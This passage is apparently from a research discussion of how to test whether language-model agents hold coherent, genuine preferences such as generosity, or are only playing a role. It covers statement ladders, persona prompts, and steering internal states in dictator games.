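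Rewording can also change a statement's meaning. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a method that depends less on single words. It orders seven statements in a ladder from least to most worth choosing, and has the model choose between each one and the same outside statement. A coherent model should choose the ladder statement at least as often with each step up. For an agent with a generous persona, each step could give the other player more at the same cost to the agent.

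Zhou and Ackerman's competition would also be more informative if agents were given personas. If an agent told to care about strangers writes no better when strangers benefit, its generosity in games is probably a narrow habit. If it does write better, the preference extends beyond the choices the prompt most obviously suggests, although an agent thoroughly playing a role would also write better.

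A model can have an internal state behind its choices and still be playing a role, because it may play a miser using a state that represents what the miser wants. Researchers can test whether that state is specific to the agent's own choices. They could steer a model towards generosity and ask it both to play as dictator and to predict what a stranger would give. If the gift and the prediction rise together, the state probably represents generosity in general, and the model uses it for any character, including the one it is playing. If only its own gift rises, the case for calling the state the agent's preference is stronger.
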